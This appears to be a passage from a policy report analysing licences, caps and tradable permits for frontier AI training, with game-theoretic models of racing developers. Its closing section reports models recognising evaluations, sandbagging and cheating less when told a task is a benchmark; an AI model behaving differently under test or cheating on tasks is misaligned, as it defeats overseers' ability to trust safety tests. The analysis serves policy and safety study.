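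A shortage of verifiers could leave companies queuing for one, and the proposal partly allows for this. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there are enough. Latecomers would have less protection, because a company that grows into the top tier once the system is running would have 90 days to find a verifier, and existing companies may already have hired the best ones.

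The Secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90. The Secretary would need to make a new finding each time a final order was renewed. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem, and could demand a hearing. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one.

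A licence makes the developer wait until the authority is satisfied, whereas this bill lets the developer carry on until the government can show an imminent danger. Nobody gains by filing early, because developers don't queue for permission. But cutting safety work short doesn't delay a developer either, unless an auditor or verifier notices and the company fears the consequences.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, states that federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would rule out another unpublished approval process on those grounds, though an administration might still claim that an export control had a different basis. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic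 risk. The sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them, which favours smaller developers over time. This rule works well if ordinary companies can soon afford 10²⁶ operations, but much less well under the trend that Ansari described, in which a model needs fewer training operations to reach a dangerous capability.

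### A ban with a regulator attached

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House). Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers both training and deployment, although press accounts have differed over which of the two the bill's approval process would apply to. Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and review processes for safe "development and deployment", and the agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage.

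Nobody would be allowed to develop or deploy superintelligence, so no agency could license it. The sponsors define it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and as AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

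Whom this would favour depends heavily on the definition. Existing models already match skilled people on many tasks. If the ban covered them, the agency would have to oversee their destruction, and today's leading companies would lose the most. If it did not, those companies could keep selling them during the pause while nobody could train a better one. A newcomer with money but no model would have to wait, possibly for years, for Congress to create the agency and for the agency to write its rules. The pause would stop the race, but the race could restart abruptly when the rules took effect, with every developer ready to begin.

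### Anthropic's proposals and the waiting period

Anthropic has proposed several versions of its preferred law. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to test their models and publish a safety framework and a summary of the test results. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic described the wording of that provision as "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite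 it.

Amodei's November essay went further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its proposals. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The law would also set a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI, and would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes this industry-wide measure as capability thresholds, under which a company could not train or deploy a more capable model without matching gains in safety and security.

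Amodei's testing proposal comes closest to a licence to train. It would let the government use a defined administrative process to block releases and "internal frontier training" that posed an unacceptable risk, a lower bar than the imminent catastrophe required by the FRONTIER Act. But it would not require every developer to get permission before starting. The capability thresholds could become such a requirement, depending on who decides whether a company's safety work has kept up.

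The speed limit would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

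How much a wait slows a company depends on how often it trains a new model. If it trained one every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its best model out of capabilities research for a third to a half of the time. If it trained one every three months, a 90-day wait would last until the next model was ready, so the company would always be doing that research with its previous model.

Developers cannot shorten a fixed wait by submitting half-finished safety work, as they could with a review, because the wait is the same length for everyone. They still have a reason to finish training sooner, because the wait starts when training ends.

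The wait could narrow the gap between companies or preserve it. If a model counts as significantly more capable only when it beats every other model in the industry, the leader has to wait but a follower can catch up without waiting. If each model is instead compared with the company's own previous one, everyone waits and the order stays much the same. A narrower gap would help competition but could also tempt developers to cut back on safety, as happens in the race models. The wait partly offsets that temptation by making a new lead less valuable, since the leader could not immediately use it to gain another.

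None of these American proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any bill. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety.

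### Europe and China

The European Union regulates frontier developers without licensing them. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not need approval before training or releasing a model, so, as under the FRONTIER Act, the authority has to intervene to stop it. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, and to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

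China comes closer to requiring a licence, but only for public release. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators test the model first, and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing. The standard covers political content as well as security. The measures exempt models that are not offered to the public in China, so a training run does not need approval under them. The Cyberspace Administration of China had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024, which suggests that it approves whoever qualifies rather than limiting the number of approvals.

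### The four questions applied

The following table sets these arrangements against the questions that applied to the gold plot.

| Arrangement | Who has priority? | How many may take part? | What keeps the permission alive? | May the holder sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026: approval of some releases | Officials decide | No announced limit | No published rule | No published rule |
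| S. 2938: testing before deployment | Nobody | No limit | Continued compliance | No |
| FRONTIER Act: registration | Nobody | No limit | Yearly renewal and a fee | No, and a sale of the model requires a renewed statement |
| Sanders–Casar: pause, then review | Nobody | No new advanced models during the pause; no limit on developers afterwards | Compliance with the agency's rules | No provision for sale |
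| Amodei's principles: power to block | Nobody | No limit | Passing tests and keeping safety in step with capability | No provision for sale |
| EU: notification | Nobody | No limit | Continued compliance | No |
| China: approval of public services | Perhaps the earliest to file | No limit | Compliance with content and security rules | No |

Where the law requires permission, that permission is in effect a qualification licence, and none of these schemes rations computation either. They therefore avoid the hardest problem of the fixed-number licence, which is choosing five winners from eight qualified applicants. Slow reviews could still delay developers where officials must finish testing a model before its release, but not where developers may proceed during the review, as in Europe.

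### Would such rules protect the leading companies?

Critics have made this charge since Altman's testimony. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that licensing would raise barriers to entry and let large companies shape the rules. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators had the technical standards to decide who deserved a licence, and warned that licensing could strengthen incumbents. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and repeated the charge of capture against Amodei's November plan.

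These critics treat several effects as one, though each needs different evidence. The easiest to measure is the cost of compliance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, a compliance team of 20 would cost $8 million a year, or $24 million over three years. The following figures compare that sum with the minimum that a company in each of the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act would have spent on AI.

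| Tier | Minimum AI spending over three years | Compliance team as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | 2.4% |
| Very large | $10 billion | 0.24% |

The team is an assumption, and audits would add to the bill. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be unlikely to decide whether a company with $1 billion to spend entered the industry. The cost of computation is a much greater obstacle. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. A newcomer that trained a single model just above 10²⁶ operations would fall in the lowest tier and would only have to submit reports. If it had to employ the same team, that would be a real burden, since one year of salaries would equal 11% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for such a run.

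Size tiers address much of the objection about cost. Unlike the cement rules that Ryan studied, the FRONTIER Act places its heaviest requirements on companies that are already large. It also counts affiliates' revenue and spending, so a large company can't avoid the upper tiers by training its models through a small subsidiary.

Several bills apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that startups dispute whether this exemption spares them. They may be right if large customers or developers pass their own obligations on to them by contract. Only evidence from the companies themselves, such as what they have spent since California's law took effect in January 2026, could settle this.

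The exemptions also weaken the bill's safety protections. A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. One that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would escape registration, the safety framework and the yearly audit, even if its model was as dangerous as any other. The bill therefore makes entry easiest for well-funded laboratories without a product, which have little commercial reputation to lose.

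Delay can harm a newcomer more than paperwork does. A startup that spends $50 million a month and has no other model to sell would need another $150 million to survive a three-month review. An established company would keep earning money from its previous model during the same review, and could use the new one internally unless the rules cover internal use. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the reported approval, a delay that a large company can easily bear. No newcomer has yet gone through the process, so nobody knows whether officials would move as fast for a company without Altman's access to the White House.

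Amodei's proposed waiting period would burden newcomers less than a review of releases would, because a company could sell its new model while waiting to use it for research. Leading companies would give up more than newcomers, because they have the most automated research to postpone. Anthropic has given up little by comparison so far, since the proposed legal wait is four to six times as long as the one it has adopted.

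Influence over the standard is harder to measure and probably matters most. Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic, because the law would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic had already introduced. But the proposals would also benefit Anthropic if it had simply been right about which practices were needed. To show capture, a critic would have to point to a requirement that burdens rivals without reducing risk, or to a missing requirement that would have burdened Anthropic.

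The October draft is the best evidence of the latter. It did not require evaluators to hold a licence and set a high bar for government intervention, so it would have left Anthropic under lighter supervision than the FRONTIER Act would. This fits the charge that companies shape the rules in their own interest, but not the claim that they do it by making regulation expensive, since the draft would have cost every developer less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the same concern on safety grounds, and considers even the best practices that Anthropic encourages others to copy woefully inadequate. A standard modelled on the leading developer's practices could suit that developer and still be too weak to protect the public.

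Amodei's November plan answers some of Karpf's criticism. In September Karpf objected that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, and pointed out that the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and asked for compulsory evaluators and a government veto. He also supports two measures that an incumbent seeking only a comfortable federal rule would not ask for: developers would remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the regulations, and states could pass stricter laws in most areas.

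Karpf's doubts about the evaluators still apply. He argues that people who sit beside Anthropic's engineers, study the same models and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because each very large developer would hire its own verifier, and a lenient one may attract more business. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and meet conflict-of-interest rules. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be strict.

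Some rules would favour particular business models regardless of what compliance costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, counts as a substantial change that requires a new risk assessment. This is sensible because a company cannot recall weights once others have copied them, but it affects only developers who give their models away and so compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on price. Amodei's call to "crack down on distillation", part of a policy towards China, could also reduce a real danger. If the same restriction applied domestically, it would remove one of the cheapest ways for a lagging company to catch up.

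## Could training be capped and the permits traded?

A government could cap the total computation that developers use for training and let them trade permits within the cap, much as fishers trade catch shares. This would slow the whole industry without fixing the number of developers. No country has tried it, so the evidence comes from proposals, simple models and other markets. Other related proposals would reward the safest models or restrict how companies use their computers.

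### Auctioned permits with a discount for safety

In Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, caps the computation available for them over a set period, and auctions permits that developers may resell. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings determine a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. Random audits and escalating penalties discourage cheating.

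Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so these figures are invented. Two developers each plan a run of 100 units. The safer one has a multiplier of 0.8 and needs 80 permits, while the other has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, the safer developer spends $70 million less on permits than its rival. The rival would gain by adopting the same safeguards if they cost less than that.

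This incentive depends on the price of permits. At $100,000 each, the saving falls to $7 million, and a safety programme that costs $20 million no longer pays for itself. The European carbon market, Christoph's model for the scheme, had too many permits in its early years, and the price crashed. Issuing too many permits for computation would loosen the limit on training and weaken the reward for safety.

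The discount also favours large developers if safeguards cost about the same whatever the size of the run. At $1 million a permit, the $20 million programme would save more than it costs on a run of 100 units, but on a run of 20 units it would save only $14 million.

The multiplier changes how much training the cap allows. A thousand permits cover 1,250 units of computation if every developer has a multiplier of 0.8, but only about 667 if every multiplier is 1.5. Evaluators who are too generous therefore allow more training as well as riskier training.

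The cap would slow the industry, but developers with permits could still race to finish first. If launching before a rival is worth $500 million, a developer will not delay its model for a $70 million discount. The multiplier works better for safeguards that cost money than for those that take time.

Permits would probably attract speculators. According to Gupta's *AI compute has a governance problem*, three regulated exchanges had announced competing products for trading computing power by 2026. Permits that expired after a year would discourage long-term hoarding. But unless the law limited how many permits a company could hold, a large company might still buy them to block a competitor, like the quarry owner who kept a deposit idle.

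An auction at least charges newcomers and established companies the same price. Newcomers still have to raise the money, but they don't have to buy from competitors who got their permits for free.

### Free allowances based on output

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes free allowances for inference, the computation a trained model uses to answer its users. The scheme is meant to save energy and help smaller companies. It excludes training because capping it might harm research. The allowances are free because companies might otherwise move abroad.

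A company's allowance is

A = O × B × C,

where O is the amount of computation it currently uses to serve customers, B is a benchmark for the energy each operation should need, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. Companies that use less energy than the benchmark can sell their spare allowances.

Suppose the benchmark is one unit of energy per unit of computation and an allowance is worth $1 million. A company that uses 1,000 units of computation receives allowances worth $1 billion, one that uses 10 units receives $10 million worth, and a newcomer without customers receives none. The paper rejects equal shares because they would force a company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, to limit its service. That is a good reason to avoid a sudden change, but allocating by computation gives the largest companies the most free allowances.

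According to the paper, efficient startups would earn money by selling allowances. In the example, a small company that needs 20% less energy than the benchmark could sell $2 million worth, but an equally efficient large company could sell $200 million worth. Large companies may also be more efficient. The paper itself reports that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

The formula also encourages growth, which the paper's mathematical model leaves out. In the model, a company that uses *x* units of computation loses 1/*x*ᵏ from imperfect performance and pays *a* for each unit. It therefore chooses

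*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k* + 1)).

If a permit costs *b* per unit, the company's cost per unit rises from *a* to *a* + *b*. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1.

This calculation treats the company's free allowance as fixed, but under the formula, using more computation this year brings a larger allowance later. Some carbon markets set the benchmark at 90% of average efficiency. If each unit of computation likewise earned back 90% of a permit, the real cost of using a permit would be a tenth of its price, ignoring interest. The company would then use about 9.5 units, and most of the reduction would disappear.

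The scheme could even speed up training. Companies would need allowances for chips that serve customers but not for chips used in training, so they would have a reason to move chips to training. If the formula were extended to training, companies would again race to build a record, as they would under grandfathering.

### A contest to exceed the safety standard

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest in which companies compete on safety. The regulator announces a minimum standard and a deadline, and companies submit finished models. Any model that meets the standard may launch. The regulator then pairs these models at random, and the company with the better safety score in each pair wins a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers cannot recover what they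 spent.

With only a minimum standard, a company spends just enough to pass. The prize gives it a reason to spend more. Suppose passing costs $50 million, and each company's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from zero to $40 million. Each company knows its own value but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, a company that values the prize at *v* million dollars spends an extra *v*²/80 million. That is $5 million for a company that values the prize at $20 million, and $20 million for one that values it at $40 million. If a company spent more than this, each further dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings.

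Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these gains for imaginary companies, using two assumed distributions of how much the companies value approval and the prize. A simulation with 100,000 trials confirmed that a company does worse if it departs from the predicted strategy.

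The only AI models they trained were small image classifiers, which they used to test whether better compliance costs more. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal errors between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Because collecting such data costs money, this supports their assumption that better compliance costs more, but it doesn't show that a contest would make frontier models safer. Also, only companies in the contest are offered a prize in the comparison, so the higher participation partly reflects the subsidy.

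The deadline works as a filing window, since submitting early gains nothing. But if the next contest is a year away, a company running late has a strong reason to rush. More frequent contests would reduce this pressure. The contest also comes too late to prevent accidents during training or internal use.

Every model that passes may launch, so approval is not scarce and speculation is less of a concern. Newcomers can enter on the same terms, but the choice of prize matters to them. An ordinary tax credit is worth little to a startup with no profits, while faster approval may be worth a great deal.

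### Permits to build computing power

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines an agreement between the United States and China with permits that cover building computers and robots, not individual training runs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* explains that governments would auction the permits, let companies trade them, and distribute the revenue to citizens. Rodriguez and Cox add that countries would use the system to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

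The permits alone would not stop companies from racing with the computers they have. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes a separate limit on how capable models may be. Both countries would raise the limit at the same time and inspect each other's data centres. Companies could still hurry to reach the limit, but they would gain less from a lead because they could not exceed it.

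A newcomer might not need a permit, because it could rent computers from a company that had one. This would work less well if permit holders also developed AI and refused to rent to competitors.

### Limits on how companies use their computers

The AI Futures Project also suggests rules that the United States could adopt alone. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The others would let development continue.

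| Rule | How a company might cheat | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of computing power serves outside customers | Have a customer generate training data and send it back | Ban buying AI-generated data and training on customer data |
| At least 25% goes to safety research | Present work on capabilities as safety research | Publish the results and most of the code |
| AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Disguise AI research as other work | Let auditors inspect how the company uses its models |
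| Each company creates less than a 1% existential risk per month | Pressure the people who assess the risk | Combine estimates from several independent assessors |

Publishing safety research makes companies less tempted to pass off capabilities work as safety research, because competitors would share the benefits of work the company paid for. It could also discourage researchers from testing safety methods on the company's best technology, since publication might reveal trade secrets. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and adjust the publication rules before raising it.

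The customer and safety shares leave 5% of a company's computing power for improving capabilities. A company with 1,000 units could use 50, and a company with 100 could use 5. Both would slow down, but the larger one would keep its advantage. A company could also raise its limit by buying more chips, so the rule does not cap the total.

Newcomers may also have no customers, so a startup might have to leave 70% of its chips idle or use them to run somebody else's model. An exemption for small developers would solve this, provided large companies could not use subsidiaries to claim it. The Institute for Progress proposes a similar shift of computing power towards serving customers and safer research, but only once automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk.

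The nine-month age limit is at least three times as long as the wait Amodei has proposed. It would slow companies most when AI was improving quickly, and it might give the public access to a model before its developer could use it for AI research. Developers would still want to finish training early so that the nine months began sooner. A newcomer might benefit, since it could do its research with any public model that was old enough, if the owner's terms allowed this.

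The monthly risk ceiling comes from an example in which three companies together create a 40% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If each company creates an independent 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. With five companies, it takes about ten months. To keep the combined risk steady, the government would have to lower the ceiling whenever another company joined, which would give established companies a safety argument for keeping newcomers out.

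The AI Futures Project considers a risk of 1% a month enormously high, but doubts that companies could easily keep it even that low. It prefers a risk ceiling in principle because companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety. But risk estimates depend on judgement, and it would be easier for a government to punish a company it disliked with risk estimates than with a common limit on computation.

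### Export quotas for chips

In January 2025 the United States announced country quotas for advanced AI chips. Most countries outside a group of close allies could each have imported about 50,000 chips by the end of 2027, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips would not have counted toward the quota. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so buyers never had to compete under the quotas.

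Under a country quota, officials still need a way to divide the chips among companies. If they approve orders as they arrive until the quota runs out, companies have a reason to order before their data centres are ready, much as power developers joined the grid queue with unfinished plans. An exemption for small orders also encourages buyers to split large orders among several companies. Giving each company its own share would prevent the rush, but officials would then have to decide who deserved a share.

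### What counts as one training run?

Christoph acknowledges that developers could avoid the permit system by splitting a run into smaller parts. Suppose a run needs a permit above 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later trains it further with another 5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁶, but neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main run because it is impractical to measure a model again after every round of fine-tuning. That is reasonable when the threshold is used only to identify models for closer examination, but under a cap it would let developers avoid buying permits by moving more of the training to later stages.

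A developer can also combine several models, each below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that powerful AI systems increasingly combine multiple models with other software, and that their abilities depend on the whole system. Ten models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each would together have used five times the threshold.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* outlines a stricter way to count computation, which traces all the computations that affected a model's output. These could include those an earlier model used to produce training data for a later one. This method would close many loopholes, but a developer might not know how much computation went into data or models it obtained from others. A simpler solution is to count all the training a company and its affiliates do in a year, instead of counting each run separately.

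A developer could also spread a single run across several data centres. If four cloud providers each carried out 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, none of them would see a run of 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would have to compare their records and identify the customer behind all four accounts.

Ordinary consumer chips are a smaller loophole for now, because pooling huge numbers of them is uneconomic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments under Plan A would respond if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could cap these chips too, or require a design that prevents their use for AI training.

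### When training needs less computation

Better algorithms weaken a cap even if every developer obeys it. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, 100 permits would allow as much capability as 900 did at the start. To keep capabilities steady, the regulator would have to withdraw two-thirds of the remaining permits every year. Companies that had paid for long-lasting permits would object, which is a reason to make permits expire quickly.

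In 2024 *Certified Safe* predicted that cheaper computers and better methods would reduce the cost of training a model as capable as one at the legal threshold from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That figure does not measure training computation, but it shows how quickly an estimate of what a given amount of computation can do may become outdated.

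A cap could speed up these improvements. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American export restrictions encouraged DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to find methods that needed less computation. The paper presents this as a benefit because it saves energy. It would be a problem for a regulator trying to limit dangerous capabilities, because expensive permits would encourage research that makes the permits less effective.

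The regulator could lower the cap or test capabilities directly, but neither is simple. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on computation thresholds, but a permit system would do this every time it priced or refused a run. The risk multiplier would help only if evaluators could predict which runs were likely to produce dangerous models.

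### Enforcement inside the chip

Chips that block large runs without a licence could also check permits, but most existing chips would need to be modified or replaced. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with wide access to companies would be enough for rules within the United States. It also suggests using software to prove how a company used its computers. This software would be hard to fool without tampering with the hardware. An agreement between countries would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor the network connections between chips.

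Astral Codex Ten writes that the technology to verify Plan A would take one to two years to develop. The plan's forecasters estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Faster improvements in algorithms would shorten that time. If researchers could train dangerous models on a university's computers, a few hidden machines might be enough to defeat the agreement.

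Better enforcement also gives the government more power. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that poorly designed controls on computation could threaten privacy and centralise power, and Christoph wants safeguards against surveillance of private research. A chip that needs official approval for every large run could stop a developer from exceeding the cap, but an official could also use it to block a company that had bought enough permits.

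## Which licence design would slow unsafe racing and keep entry open?

The most promising design would license every developer who meets a safety standard, consider applications in rounds, and remove most of the reward for finishing first. It does not require choosing a single winner or capping the industry's total computation. Its weaknesses are that every additional training run adds risk and that nobody knows how often safety tests catch careless work.

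The two-firm game allows a comparison with the alternatives. Its prize is 100, and the risk of disaster is 2% for a careful run and 10% for a hurried one. In a disaster, each firm loses 100 and society loses 2,000. These numbers are invented, so the useful results are which choice does better and how small a change in the numbers would reverse that ranking.

### An exclusive licence for the first to finish

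If the first firm to finish wins an exclusive licence, the game doesn't change, so both firms still hurry and society's expected loss is still 100.

Suppose the authority tests each finished model and refuses a licence to any that fails. The test detects a share *q* of hurried runs and passes every careful one. If one firm's model fails and the other's passes, the other firm gets the licence.

A hurried firm facing a careful rival escapes detection with probability 1 − *q* and can then expect 90. If the test catches it, it wins nothing and still bears the 2% risk from the rival's model, which costs it 2. Its expected payoff is

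90(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 90 − 92*q*.

A careful firm facing the same rival can expect 48. Care is therefore better when 90 − 92*q* is less than 48, or

*q* > 42/92 ≈ 0.46.

Against a hurried rival, a careful firm gets 98 if the test catches the rival and −10 if it doesn't. If the test catches a hurried run with probability *q*, the careful firm can expect 108*q* − 10. If both firms hurry, each gets 40 on average unless the test catches both, so each can expect 40(1 − *q*²). Care is therefore the better response to a hurried rival once *q* exceeds about 0.40. If the test catches more than 46% of hurried runs, a firm does better by being careful whether its rival is careful or hurried, and society can expect to gain 60.

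False alarms hardly affect this threshold, which would rise only to 0.48 if the test also failed a fifth of careful runs. Retakes matter more, because a test that catches 70% of hurried runs on one attempt would stop only 34% of them if firms could try three times and the results were independent. A penalty makes a weaker test sufficient. If a firm that failed also lost a deposit of 50, the threshold would fall to 0.30.

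In the game, only the winner's run is dangerous, which makes this design look better than it is. The losing firm also trains a model, and an accident could happen during that training. If each careful run carries a 2% risk, society's expected gain falls from 60 to 20.

### A filing window and a shared market

The authority could instead open a filing window and license every firm that qualifies. Suppose both firms train and split the market equally, and each bears the risk from both runs.

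| One firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 46 | 38 |
| Firm hurries | 38 | 30 |

Without any test, being careful comes out 8 ahead of hurrying in each column, because hurrying no longer brings in more customers and only adds to the risk. But two careful runs have a combined risk of disaster of about 4%. That is an expected loss of 80 for society, which leaves it an expected gain of only 20.

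This result depends on the equal split. If a firm could launch early by hurrying and take more than 58% of the market, it would again gain by hurrying. Firms may therefore still race to launch even if a filing window stops them from racing to apply.

More entrants also reduce society's expected gain. A third careful run would cost society another 40, turning the expected gain of 20 into a loss of 20. The game leaves out customers' gains from competition, such as lower prices, so a third firm could still be worthwhile if it brought at least 40 in such gains.

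Weakening the reward for first place could greatly reduce risk. In Gan's model of three racing developers, the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 49% if a head start matters half as much, and to 12% if it doesn't matter at all. These figures suggest that a rule could be useful without ending the race, though competition for first place accounts for less of the danger when the starting risk is lower.

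### An auction or a market in permits

Suppose the government auctions one exclusive licence and bars everyone else from training. This time there is only one risky run, and the holder has no rival to beat. It can expect 98 from a careful run and 90 from a hurried one, so it is careful, and society can expect to gain 60.

Two equal firms would bid up to 100, since the loser gets no prize and still bears the 2% risk. An established company might bid more. It would pay up to 130 to stop a rival from getting the licence if the rival's new model would destroy 30 worth of its existing business. The richest firm, or the one with the most to protect, will therefore probably win, and nobody else can enter until the licence expires.

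The holder also has only a weak reason to be cautious, because hurrying lowers its payoff by only 8. If a foreign company can train a competing model without a licence, the holder faces the original game again and hurries too.

A capped system of risk-weighted permits like Christoph's could include a reserve for entrants and an expiry date. Such a system would limit the whole industry's pace without choosing a winner, and a newcomer could buy enough permits for one run instead of an entire licence.

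But permits don't remove the reward for finishing first. In the original game, a firm gains 42 by hurrying against a careful rival and 50 by hurrying against a hurried one. For care to be the better choice in both cases, the extra permits for a hurried run would have to cost more than 50, half the value of the prize. The regulator would also have to set the right cap, lower it as algorithms improve, judge the risk of each run before it starts, and find out who really controls each applicant to the reserve.

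| Design | Racing | Speculation | Entry | Risky runs | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence for the first to finish | Both firms hurry | Little, since winning requires a finished model | Open until somebody wins | One, or two if the loser's training is dangerous | Who finished first |
| The same, with a safety test | Both are careful if the test catches over 46% of hurried runs | Little | Open until somebody wins | One, or two if the loser's training is dangerous | Whether a finished model came from careful work |
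| Filing window and shared market | Both are careful if hurrying brings less than 58% of the market | Little, since licences are not scarce | Open to all who qualify | One for each firm | Whether each applicant meets the standard |
| One auctioned licence | The holder is careful if it has no rival and care is cheap | Likely if the holder may resell | Closed until the licence expires | One | What the licence covers and whether anyone trains without it |
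| Capped, risk-weighted permits | Slower overall, but firms may still race to finish | Limited by expiry | Open through purchase and the reserve | As many as the permits allow | The right cap, each run's risk, and who counts as new |

### How reliable are safety tests?

Studies from 2026 do not measure *q*, but they show several ways a test that looks strong could be weak. Many models can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model may hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging), or may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute that O'Brien cites, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

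A small experiment suggests how much this could matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

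Suppose hurried models cheat at Fable 5.2's rates, and a regulator fails any model that cheats at least once in five independent trials. The regulator would catch 87% of the hurried models that did not identify the trials as tests, but only 30% of those that did. That difference moves *q* from well above the 0.46 threshold to well below it. Nine trials would raise the 30% to 48%. More trials would also fail more careful models, but as the game shows, a moderate number of false alarms weakens the incentive only slightly.

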